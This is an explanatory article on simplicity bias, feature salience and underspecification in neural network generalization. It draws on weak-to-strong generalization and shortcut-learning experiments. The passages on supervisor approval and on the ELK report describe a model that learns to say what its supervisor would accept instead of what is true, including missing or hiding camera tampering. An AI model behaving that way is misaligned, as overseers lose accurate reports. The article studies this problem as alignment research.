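# Simplicity bias and feature salience in the generalization of pretrained models

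## What labelled examples leave undecided

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn functions that are simple by some stated measure. A concept is more salient in a given pretrained model when less training is needed to make the model's output depend on it. Simplicity bias and salience matter because labelled examples almost never determine what a network will do with an input unlike them. Several rules fit the labels, and the labels alone cannot explain which of these rules, or which mixture of them, the trained network computes.

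This matters in practice because people increasingly use models on kinds of cases they have not labelled. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human grader could reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, so the developers would have to train on easier cases and hope that the model applies the right rule to the harder ones.

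### Pretraining, fine-tuning and probes

A large language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task, each labelled with the answer they want. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this as a successful recipe for language tasks and note that the second stage sometimes uses no more than a few hundred labelled examples. Most of what the model can compute about a text is therefore in place before fine-tuning begins.

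Here, a feature is a property of the input that a model can compute and use to predict a label. The length of a text and the presence of the word "therefore" are both features. The validity of an argument may or may not be one, depending on the model. As a model processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called internal activations, that contain what the model has computed so far.

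Researchers can look for a concept in those numbers with a linear probe. They freeze the model, collect the activations *h* that it produces for a set of labelled inputs, and fit a logistic regression to predict the labels. The regression multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability: p = σ(w·h + b). The research group EleutherAI, for instance, fitted such probes to layer 16 of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. A probe that does well on new inputs shows that a weighted sum is enough to read the concept off the activations, but not that the model's own output depends on the concept.

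### A supervisor who can check only short solutions

Suppose a supervisor wants a model that distinguishes correct mathematical solutions from incorrect ones. The supervisor can check a solution of a few lines but not one of forty pages, so they label only the short ones. People who write short correct solutions tend to sound confident, and people who are guessing tend to hedge. The table shows how three rules classify seven solutions.

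| Solution | Is it correct? | Is it confidently worded? | Would the supervisor approve? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short: "17 × 6 = 102, because 60 + 42 = 102." | yes | yes | yes | accept |
| 2. Short: "Two odd numbers have an even sum: (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1)." | yes | yes | yes | accept |
| 3. Short: "91 is probably prime, nothing seems to divide it." (91 = 7 × 13) | no | no | no | reject |
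| 4. Short: "Maybe √9 + √16 = √25, so 5?" (the sum is 7) | no | no | no | reject |
| 5. Long: a sound proof, full of "it seems that", which loses the supervisor on page 12 | yes | no | no | none |
| 6. Long: an assured proof with a gap on page 31 that the supervisor would miss | no | yes | yes | none |
| 7. Long: an assured proof of a claim that the supervisor happens to know is false | no | yes | no | none |

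Each of the seven solutions can receive one of two verdicts, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to fill in a column. Only eight of these match all four labels, one for each way of judging the three long solutions. The three rules in the table are among the eight. Correctness is the intended concept, the property that the supervisor wants the model to learn. The other two are rival concepts, which fit the labels as well or nearly as well but give different answers elsewhere.

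One of the two rivals is harder to eliminate than the other. In a larger set of short solutions, a few would be confidently worded but wrong, or hedged but correct. If there were 10 of these in 1,000 solutions, a model that judged by tone would get 99% of the labels right, and the supervisor could lower that figure by adding more hedged but correct examples. Adding examples can't eliminate "what the supervisor would approve", because the labels are the supervisor's approvals and this rule fits all of them, including the mistakes.

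Real mathematics tests contain such rival rules. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to look for better ways of training a model to verify answers. The agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem is often correct, so choosing it could replace checking the mathematics.

The worry about approval is older, and *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, contains a well-known statement of it. In the report's example, a model predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever has happened. The model may have detected the tampering even though no viewer of the footage could, and the problem is how to train it to report it. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a post on the same problem, distinguishes two things such training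 might produce. Direct translation puts what the model has inferred into human terms, while the "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from looking at the data. As long as the people who supply the labels judge correctly, the two give the same answers and so earn the same scores in training.

### Underspecification

This is an example of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training set. In the running example, the held-out data would be more short solutions. A model that judges by tone would do almost as well on them as one that judges by correctness, so this standard test would not show that a model was judging by tone.

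D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the data favour the wrong feature. One skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink may reflect information that the rest of the photograph lacks, in which case a model must use it to get the best possible score on the training distribution. Under pure underspecification, a model with the intended rule would score just as well as the others, but nothing in the pipeline would favour it.

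An epidemic model with two unknowns can fit the same early case counts and predict very different peaks. Let β be the rate at which infected people transmit a disease and D the average number of days they stay infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so the two curves are indistinguishable at first. But the first epidemic peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once and the second with about 40%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D at which the fitting started.

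In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created a tie of this kind by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a function of two numbers. Every training example had the form f(y − 2, y + 2) = y, so "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit all the examples. For the input (17, 5), the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. On test inputs where the rules disagree, the model's answers matched the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

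Those two shares add up to 100%, so all of the model's answers followed one of the two rules, although the labels permitted infinitely many functions. For example, taking the average of the two numbers also fits every training example, and would give 11 for (17, 5). Any weighted mixture of the two rules fits them too. It is unclear why the model used one rule more often than the other, because the rules differ in more than one way. The first rule adds where the second subtracts, and Gao and colleagues wrote the first number in Chinese numerals and the second in English words.

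Which rule a model learns from labelled examples depends partly on luck. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs in which subject and object swap places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a rule that only checks whether the words overlap would give the wrong answer.

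Chance cannot fully explain which rule the runs learned, though. Guessing would have scored 50% on the swapped sentences. The best of the 100 runs did only modestly better than that, and the worst got every pair wrong. If chance alone had chosen between syntax and word overlap, some runs should have scored near 100%, but none did. Something all the runs shared favoured the overlap rule, and chance determined how closely each run followed it.

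Tasks also vary in how underspecified they are. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures this by how many models one can train that perform alike on the training distribution but differently outside it, and concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. It suggests addressing this with additional information about the task from a source other than the labels.

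### Weak supervisors and strong students

To study the problem with numbers, researchers need a supervisor who makes mistakes and a second source of labels that does not. Burns and colleagues arrange this with two models of different sizes:

1. They fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on fresh examples, some of them wrong, are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
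3. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that reproduces its supervisor's answers, errors included, has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

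Researchers still use the measure; Wen and colleagues, for example, grade their agents' methods by it. But it doesn't show the size of the student's gain. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also yield 0.5, although the student has gained only one percentage point. Nobody can compute a PGR without true labels, which the supervisor of the forty-page proofs lacks. Experimenters therefore have to pick tasks whose answers they already have and withhold those answers from the student.

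When the labels on the short solutions are all correct, correctness and approval fit them equally well. Each mistaken label favours supervisor imitation, that is, learning to predict what the supervisor would say instead of what is true. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description, the data are stronger evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but the student may begin with a higher prior on the truth. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, fitting the weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. In practice, training is short and data are finite, so the prior can still affect the result, and students often outperform their supervisors, by amounts that vary widely between tasks.

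### Inputs without any label

In the three-step set-up, the supervisor labels every training example, well or badly. In the running example, however, the supervisor does not judge long solutions. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the term "coverage expansion" for when the student answers correctly on inputs for which the supervisor gave no usable label.

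Their example uses film reviews. A crude rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs in it more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse holds, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. A student model that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly with a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word, but it then has no basis for classifying a review that contains neither. Lang and colleagues also trained a linear probe, using only the rule's labels, on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns texts into vectors. Across five training runs, the probe misclassified at most 16% of the negative unlabelled reviews and at most 29% of the positive ones.

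The explanation uses what Lang and colleagues call the neighbourhood of an input, which is the set of inputs that count as similar to it, such as fluent paraphrases of a text, or all texts whose vectors lie within some distance of its own. Suppose the student gives neighbours the same answer. Suppose also that the data "expand" within each true class, meaning that any group that makes up a share u of the unlabelled inputs, where u exceeds some small threshold q, has neighbours that make up more than c × u of the correctly labelled inputs, for some constant c. A student that is wrong about the whole group must then be wrong about those labelled neighbours too, so it disagrees with their training labels.

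In the simplest version, with no wrong labels, if a student disagrees with a fraction ε of the labels in a class, its error rate on the unlabelled inputs in that class is at most the larger of q and ε/c. For ε = 5%, c = 0.5 and a q below 10%, the limit is 10%. The full theorems allow for wrong labels and for students that sometimes classify neighbours differently. Lang and colleagues' measurements suggest that expansion holds for the film reviews, though they had to estimate it with a heuristic search.

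How the model generalizes therefore depends on which inputs it treats as alike, and the right grouping differs from task to task. *Predicting is not Understanding* notes that training on rotated copies of images may help a model identify flowers, but not traffic signs. Film reviews are an easy case, because a paraphrase that drops the word "incredible" connects a labelled review to an unlabelled one. No paraphrase turns a three-line calculation into a forty-page proof, so any similarity between the two has to come from how the model represents them. If its activations group solutions by soundness, the hedged but valid proof in row 5 will be close to the accepted short solutions. If they group solutions by tone, the flawed proofs in rows 6 and 7 will be close to them instead. Both groupings fit the short solutions equally well, so something other than the labels must determine which rule the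 model learns.

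## What makes one rule simpler than another for a neural network

The usual explanation for why a network learns one particular rule from the labels is that it settles on the simplest rule that fits them. This explains little without a definition of "simple". Researchers have called a rule simple because random weights often produce it, because its output changes slowly as the input changes, because it depends on only a few directions in the input, or because it has a short description. They have not agreed on a single measure. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) argues that description length is a universal principle but hard to calculate for a neural network, while the measures that are easy to calculate often depend on irrelevant details of how the weights are written down.

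### Functions that random weights produce often

A network computes some function even before training, when its weights are random. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled up to ten billion sets of random weights for a small network and recorded the function that each set produced. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single output of 0 or 1. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions.

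If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The counts fit a curve on which the function of rank r has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the commonest function accounts for roughly 1% of all draws. The common functions were also the ones with short descriptions. The ideal yardstick for this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the list of answers. Nobody can compute that in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how far a compression algorithm could shorten the list. Writing K for the result, they found that the probability of a function f stays below a ceiling:

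P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives the intuition that the more conditions it takes to specify a function, the smaller the share of weight settings that satisfy them all.

This bias matters because complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so a learner that chose at random among the functions that fit its training labels would nearly always get a complicated one, and its answers on new inputs would be no better than guesses. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the probability of a function falls roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels the growth in their number. Mingard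 and colleagues then tested whether weakening the bias hurt generalization, by switching the network's non-linear function to tanh and starting training from larger random weights. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but the network generalized worse. When the function to be learned was simple, a network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs made far more mistakes on the other 64 than the strongly biased one did. Both did badly on very complex functions.

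### Low frequency and few directions

A function's frequency is how quickly its output swings back and forth as the input changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, from the slowest at 5 cycles over the input range to the fastest at 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. This happens partly because a network needs some large weights to change its output steeply, and training enlarges the weights only gradually.

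The same group nudged the weights of a trained network in random directions. The fast waves deteriorated much sooner than the slow ones, which suggests that high-frequency functions need finely tuned weights and so occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still gives this explanation, which connects frequency with the random-weight experiments. Rahaman and colleagues also added a wave-shaped error to the labels of handwritten digits. The network fitted a slow wave readily, which hurt its accuracy on the true labels, but it fitted a fast wave only late in training, after it had learned the true labels.

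*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity by how much of the input a network uses. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and a projection P keeps only k directions in the space of such lists, with k much smaller than d. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ can be mixed by adding the part of x₁ that P keeps to the part of x₂ that P discards. If the network treats the mixture just as it treats x₁, it is using only those k directions. The definition of simplicity bias also requires that a second model trained only on the discarded part classify well, to show that this part contains useful information.

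They prove that this happens in a class of artificial problems. In these problems, one feature separates two classes with a single threshold, while others separate them just as perfectly but need a more complicated boundary, for instance because one class has the value 0 and the other has either −1 or +1. An extremely wide network with one hidden layer, trained under some technical conditions, ends up using only the threshold feature, however many of the others there are.

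The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, but Morwani and colleagues also trained a small network on the output of ResNet-50, a pretrained image model whose weights they froze. ResNet-50 turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. The small network sorted photographs into two classes with 93.1% accuracy. When the researchers kept each photograph's component along a single direction in that 2,048-dimensional space and took the rest from another photograph, the network's answer still matched the first photograph's label 89.9% of the time. It matched the second photograph's label 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

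### A rule that is short but not smooth

These measures often agree, but not always. The parity function, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, takes one line to state. Yet, as *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) points out, no function is more sensitive to its input, because changing any one input always changes the answer.

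Description length and frequency can rank the same two rules in opposite orders. An example is parity on seven inputs and the rule "copy the first input, except in these three cases, where you give the opposite". Parity is simpler by description length, at least in an ordinary programming language, because the other rule has to list its exceptions. There are 341,376 ways to pick three cases out of 128, so the list takes about 18 bits. The rule with exceptions is much simpler by frequency, because its answer changes less than one time in five when one of the seven inputs changes at random, while parity's answer changes every time.

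Parity is also hard to learn. In the version that *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) discusses, the label is the parity of a few relevant inputs among many, and the learner has to find out which ones. With 5 relevant inputs out of 100, there are about 75 million possible sets. A few dozen labelled examples contain enough information to identify the right set, but researchers believe that a learner that can tolerate some wrong labels can't do much better than try them all. The labels look random to the learner until it finds the right inputs.

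A rule that people can state in a few words may still be difficult for a network. The ceiling that Valle Pérez and colleagues found allows for this, since it requires complicated functions to be rare but not every simple function to be common. A rule's length can help predict what a network will learn only if that length is measured in terms that suit the network.

### Description length as a prediction

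Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, do this by treating learning as a problem of sending a message. A sender and a receiver both have the same N inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a rule, and then whatever the receiver still needs to recover the labels exactly. If the rule gives the correct label a probability p, then that label costs −log₂ p further bits. A rule that only guesses between two labels costs 1 bit per label, and one that gives the correct label a probability of 90% costs 0.15 bits. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every rule, the expected length of the message is:

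total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to state the rule. D is the average number of excess bits per label, compared with a rule that knows the true probability of each label. Marty and colleagues predict that a network trained on N examples will learn the rule with the smallest total number of bits, L + N × D. With few examples, L makes up most of the total, which favors a short, crude rule. As N grows, the crude rule's excess bits add up, and at some point a longer, more accurate rule has the smaller total.

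To estimate L they use prequential coding. The sender and the receiver run the same training procedure, and the sender encodes each label with the help of the model trained on the labels already sent. By the end, the receiver has enough data to train the final model without any further message. The cost of stating that model is therefore the number of bits lost while the procedure was still learning:

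L ≈ Σᵢ [ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the model used to send label i, and p_N is the final model. Suppose a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 labels, 0.5 bits for the next 100 and 0.1 bits from then on. Compared with the final rate of 0.1, it uses 90 extra bits on the first 100 labels and 40 on the next 100, so L is 130 bits. By this definition, a rule is simple if the given training procedure learns it from few examples. Parity has a large L for a network that needs a great many examples to learn it, even though a person can state the rule briefly.

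Retraining after every label would take too much computing power, so Marty and colleagues retrained only at increasing dataset sizes and used each model for the block of labels that followed. To measure the complexity of one feature by itself, they trained on data with all the other features shuffled. They also allowed for half-learned rules, such as one that captures the rough outline of a digit but not the details of handwriting.

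### The coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether the digit was at least 5. Each digit was coloured red or green. In some pictures, high digits were red and low ones green, and in the rest the colours were reversed. In some experiments, the right-hand edge of the picture also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels drawn from one of two banks of random patterns. The bank indicated which colour scheme applied.

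Scenario A had no watermark, and three quarters of the pictures followed one colour scheme. A network could therefore get 75% of the labels right from the colour alone, and all of them from the shape. The account predicts that a network will use colour when it has few examples and shape when it has many, because colour is easy to learn but its errors add about 0.81 bits per label.

In Scenario B the two colour schemes were equally common, so colour alone gave no information about the label. The watermark alone gave none either, but the two together always determined the label. To use them, a network had to learn which of 100 random patterns belonged to which bank. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels at random before colouring the digits, so a network that judged by shape could score no more than 85%. A network that combined colour and watermark could predict even the flipped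 labels, much as a model of the supervisor could predict the supervisor's mistakes. The account predicts that more data will do harm here, because the network should judge by shape at first and switch to the watermark once it has enough examples to make memorizing the patterns worthwhile.

Both predictions came true. Marty and colleagues trained new networks on datasets of many sizes and measured how much accuracy each lost when they shuffled one feature among the test pictures. They defined the observed switch as the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. When they varied the reliability of colour and shape and the number of watermark patterns, the observed switches correlated with the predicted ones at 0.976. Larger banks of watermarks delayed the switch away from shape, as expected if the patterns are what make the rule complex.

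This is good evidence that the trade-off between L and D determines which feature a network uses. But the account measures how hard each feature is to learn by training the same kind of network on that feature alone, then uses those measurements to predict which one a network will use when both are available. It doesn't explain why a network learns colour faster than shape. The theory also predicts a sudden switch from one feature to the other, whereas the networks shifted gradually, because a real network can use a bit of both. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the features in the task were easy to tell apart.

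### A worked example

The following numbers are made up for illustration. A shortcut takes 100 bits to state and gets 90% of the labels right. The intended rule takes 1,000 bits and gets 99% right. Suppose that the input fully determines the label, and that each rule is exactly as confident as its accuracy warrants. The shortcut then costs

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits per label,

and the same formula gives 0.081 for the intended rule. The intended rule is 900 bits more expensive to state but saves 0.388 bits on every label, so the two total costs are equal at about 900 / 0.388, or N = 2,318 with unrounded figures. The last column of the table shows what happens if pretraining has cut the cost of stating the intended rule to 200 bits.

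| Labelled examples | Shortcut (100 bits) | Intended rule (1,000 bits) | Intended rule after pretraining (200 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 147 | 1,008 | 208 |
| 500 | 334 | 1,040 | 240 |
| 2,318 | 1,187 | 1,187 | 387 |
| 10,000 | 4,790 | 1,808 | 1,008 |

Pretraining reduces the intended rule's disadvantage to 100 bits, which lowers the crossing point to about 258 examples. With 500 labelled examples, an untrained network would learn the shortcut, while the pretrained one would learn the intended rule.

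If both rules fit every label, however, D is zero for both, and the shortcut takes 100 bits while the intended rule takes 1,000. The shorter rule is then always preferred, however much data of the same kind is added. Correctness and "what the supervisor would approve" are two such rules when the supervisor has made no mistakes on the short solutions. The developer would need either examples on which the two rules differ or a model for which correctness is the shorter rule.

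### Architecture, optimizer and data

If simplicity bias were a fixed property of neural networks, developers could do little about it except collect different data. Researchers have run several experiments to find out where it comes from.

Much of a neural network's preference for simple rules is present before training starts, since random weights are already more likely to produce simple functions. Mingard and colleagues report that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the error, finds each function about as often as one would by drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data. They say this holds only "to first order". That is enough for their question, which was why networks generalize at all, but it may not be enough to predict which of two rules a network will learn when both fit the training data well.

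Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace the bias to the activation function, the non-linear step that each unit applies to its weighted sum. The common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Teney and colleagues used an outer training loop to design a new activation function of almost any shape for each task, while an inner loop trained networks that used it. For image classification, the search gained almost nothing over ReLU, and when it started from ReLU it ended up close to a smooth variant already in wide use. For tabular data and arithmetic, it found jagged or wavy activation functions that did much better, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. A single activation function designed for 22 arithmetic-like tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5% on them, against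 19.9% for ReLU.

The same method could change which feature a network used. Teney and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to small photographs, so that either half was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function designed to favour the photograph, the network relied much more on the photograph. Designing that function required validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, and the training set had none. If training went on long enough, the network drifted back to using the digit.

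The optimizer matters as well. Developers have already used Muon, a recent alternative to the standard optimizers, to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes large steps in directions where the data show a strong pattern and small steps elsewhere. Muon splits each update to a weight matrix into separate directions and rescales them to the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) finds that SGD learns features one after another, from the strongest to the weakest, while Muon learns them all at once.

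Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit and placed it so that its position identified the digit. They trained one network with SGD and another with Muon, then tested both on digits with the pixel in the position for a different number. In the end, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network did the opposite. SGD learns strong signals first, and one pixel is a weak signal in a whole picture, though a person would probably call it the simpler clue. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the Muon network became the better of the two at recognizing digits without the pixel.

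Dragutinović and colleagues also studied rules that cover several cases at once. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The network trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, almost as well as in steps of 2. The network trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2, although it had learned all the steps in its training data. It seems to have learned them more or less separately, while the SGD network learned something they had in common. These are toy tasks, and they do not claim that the same happens in large language models. But the results show that networks trained with different optimizers can learn different rules from the same data.

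These results make it hard to attribute the bias to a single cause. The architecture determines which functions are common among the possible weight settings, and the optimizer determines the order in which training reaches them. The data determine how many errors a simpler rule would make and, as with the brightness of the pixel, how strongly each feature influences the optimizer. The bias also involves more than simplicity. On a set of house-number images, Teney and colleagues found that networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies even when the functions they computed were equally complex.

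### A pretrained model has its own ranking

One rule is therefore simpler than another only relative to a particular learner. Marty and colleagues state that the length of a rule depends on the learning procedure, because the procedure can have any amount of prior knowledge about the task built into it. Fine-tuning a pretrained model is a different procedure from training from random weights, so it has its own ranking of rules by simplicity, even if the architecture, optimizer and labelled data are the same.

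The ResNet-50 experiment illustrates how large the difference can be. One direction in the space of 2,048 numbers was nearly enough to tell two classes of photographs apart, so the rule was about as simple as possible for the small network on top. But the same rule would be enormously complicated as a function of the original pixels, because a deep network computes each of those numbers. The arrangement of the inputs can also affect frequency. Rahaman and colleagues found that a network learns a high-frequency function more easily if the inputs lie along a suitably convoluted shape, and pretraining changes how the inputs to the later layers are arranged.

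Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data reduces the complexity of the robust rule before fine-tuning begins, so a model can learn it from fewer labelled examples. The last column of the table above shows this effect. They did not test the suggestion, and all their networks started from random weights. Under the theory, pretraining could also simplify the shortcut. If it also reduced the shortcut's complexity from 100 bits to 10, the crossing point would move back up from 258 examples to about 489. If it simplified only the shortcut, the developer would need more labels than with no pretraining.

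## When a network prefers an easy feature to a more reliable one

In the running example, a model could get 99% of the labels right by judging solutions on their tone, and nearly all of them right by judging correctness. From 2018 onwards, several groups built datasets to test whether training finds the better rule, mostly using networks that started from random weights. In many of these experiments, the network used an easy feature and ignored a harder one that was at least as reliable.

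Which feature a network prefers depends on each feature's predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how well the feature alone predicts the label on the training distribution. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, regardless of whether it predicts the label.

### Digits above photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, constructed inputs in which every coordinate was a feature of known difficulty. They counted a feature as simpler if a classifier needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with it. On a linear coordinate, one class has positive values and the other has negative values, so one threshold separates them. On a "5-slab" coordinate, the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

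One dataset had a single linear coordinate and 49 5-slab coordinates, each sufficient to predict every label. To find out which ones a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some coordinates among the test examples, which breaks their connection to the label but leaves the rest of the input intact. When they shuffled the linear coordinate, the network did no better than chance. When they shuffled all the slab coordinates at once, its answers and its confidence in them stayed the same. Networks still relied on the linear coordinate when there were 249 slab coordinates. Yet when the researchers removed the linear coordinate, the networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and labeled everything correctly.

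The same thing happened with pictures. Each picture in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each picture in the other had a 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

A network that uses only the digit loses no accuracy on data of this kind, so Shah and colleagues also made the linear coordinate less reliable. For 10% of the examples, it now gave no information about the class, so a classifier that used it alone could get at most 95% right. The other coordinates were 7-slabs, each of which still predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, scored between 94% and 95% on new examples, and shuffling the linear coordinate reduced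 their accuracy to chance. An extensive search over training settings did not change this. The networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they had fitted most of those that the linear coordinate could not classify, but in a way that did not generalize to new examples.

### What an untrained network already makes easy

In the slab data, the experimenters decided which feature counted as simple. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, instead tried to predict a network's preference from the network itself. They generated pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, then fitted linear probes to the upper layers of two untrained image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Random weights already preserve a good deal of information about a picture, and colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

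Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks on labels that two features predicted equally well. When colour and shape both determined the label, probes of the trained networks recovered colour much better than shape. When shape and texture both determined it, probes recovered shape better than texture. Some layers of AlexNet held less information about the feature that was harder to recover than they had before training, even though that feature predicted every label. In both networks, the features ranked in the same order before and after training, but two pairs of features are a small test.

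Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. Half of the list contained a feature that a single weighted sum can extract, and the other half contained one that required an exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy one matched it between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the run. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and tested it on inputs where only one of the two features was informative. The network relied on the harder feature when the easy one was nearly useless, but when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied more on the easy one.

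The description-length account from the previous section is one possible explanation. Encoding each label takes 0.72 bits with a rule that is right 80% of the time and 0.47 bits with one that is right 90% of the time. Over 256 examples, the more reliable rule saves about 65 bits. The account predicts that the network will learn the easier rule if the more reliable one takes over 65 more bits to state. Hermann and Lampinen did not measure the description lengths, so this is only a possible reading of their result.

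### Predictivity and availability as separate dials

A network can be right to rely on an easy feature, because when two features each contain information the other lacks, the best classifier uses both. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier and counted as bias only the reliance that exceeded the optimal classifier's.

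Their data begin with two hidden numbers for each example, a "core" value and a "shortcut" value. Each comes from a bell curve centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The further apart the centres, the more often the sign of the number gives the right class, so μ sets the predictivity. A μ of 1.28, for example, corresponds to 90%. The researchers then turned the two numbers into an input x of 100 coordinates:

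x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here z_s and z_c are the shortcut and core values, and w_s and w_c are random directions. The multipliers α_s and α_c set each feature's availability. Doubling α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input but adds no information about the label, so the optimal classifier's decisions stay the same. If a network's decisions change, the change is due to availability alone.

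The choice of baseline matters. In these experiments, the core feature was right 90% of the time, and the core and shortcut values had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The optimal classifier then gives no weight to a shortcut with a predictivity of about 78%, because the shortcut adds nothing to the information in the core value. At 85%, the classifier gives it some weight, but less than it gives the core feature.

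Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of the two values. They measured bias as how much more closely a network's answers followed the shortcut than the core feature, minus the same score for the optimal classifier. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. They favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive, provided it was available enough. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's amplitude, deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones. Networks without a non-linear activation function showed relatively little bias.

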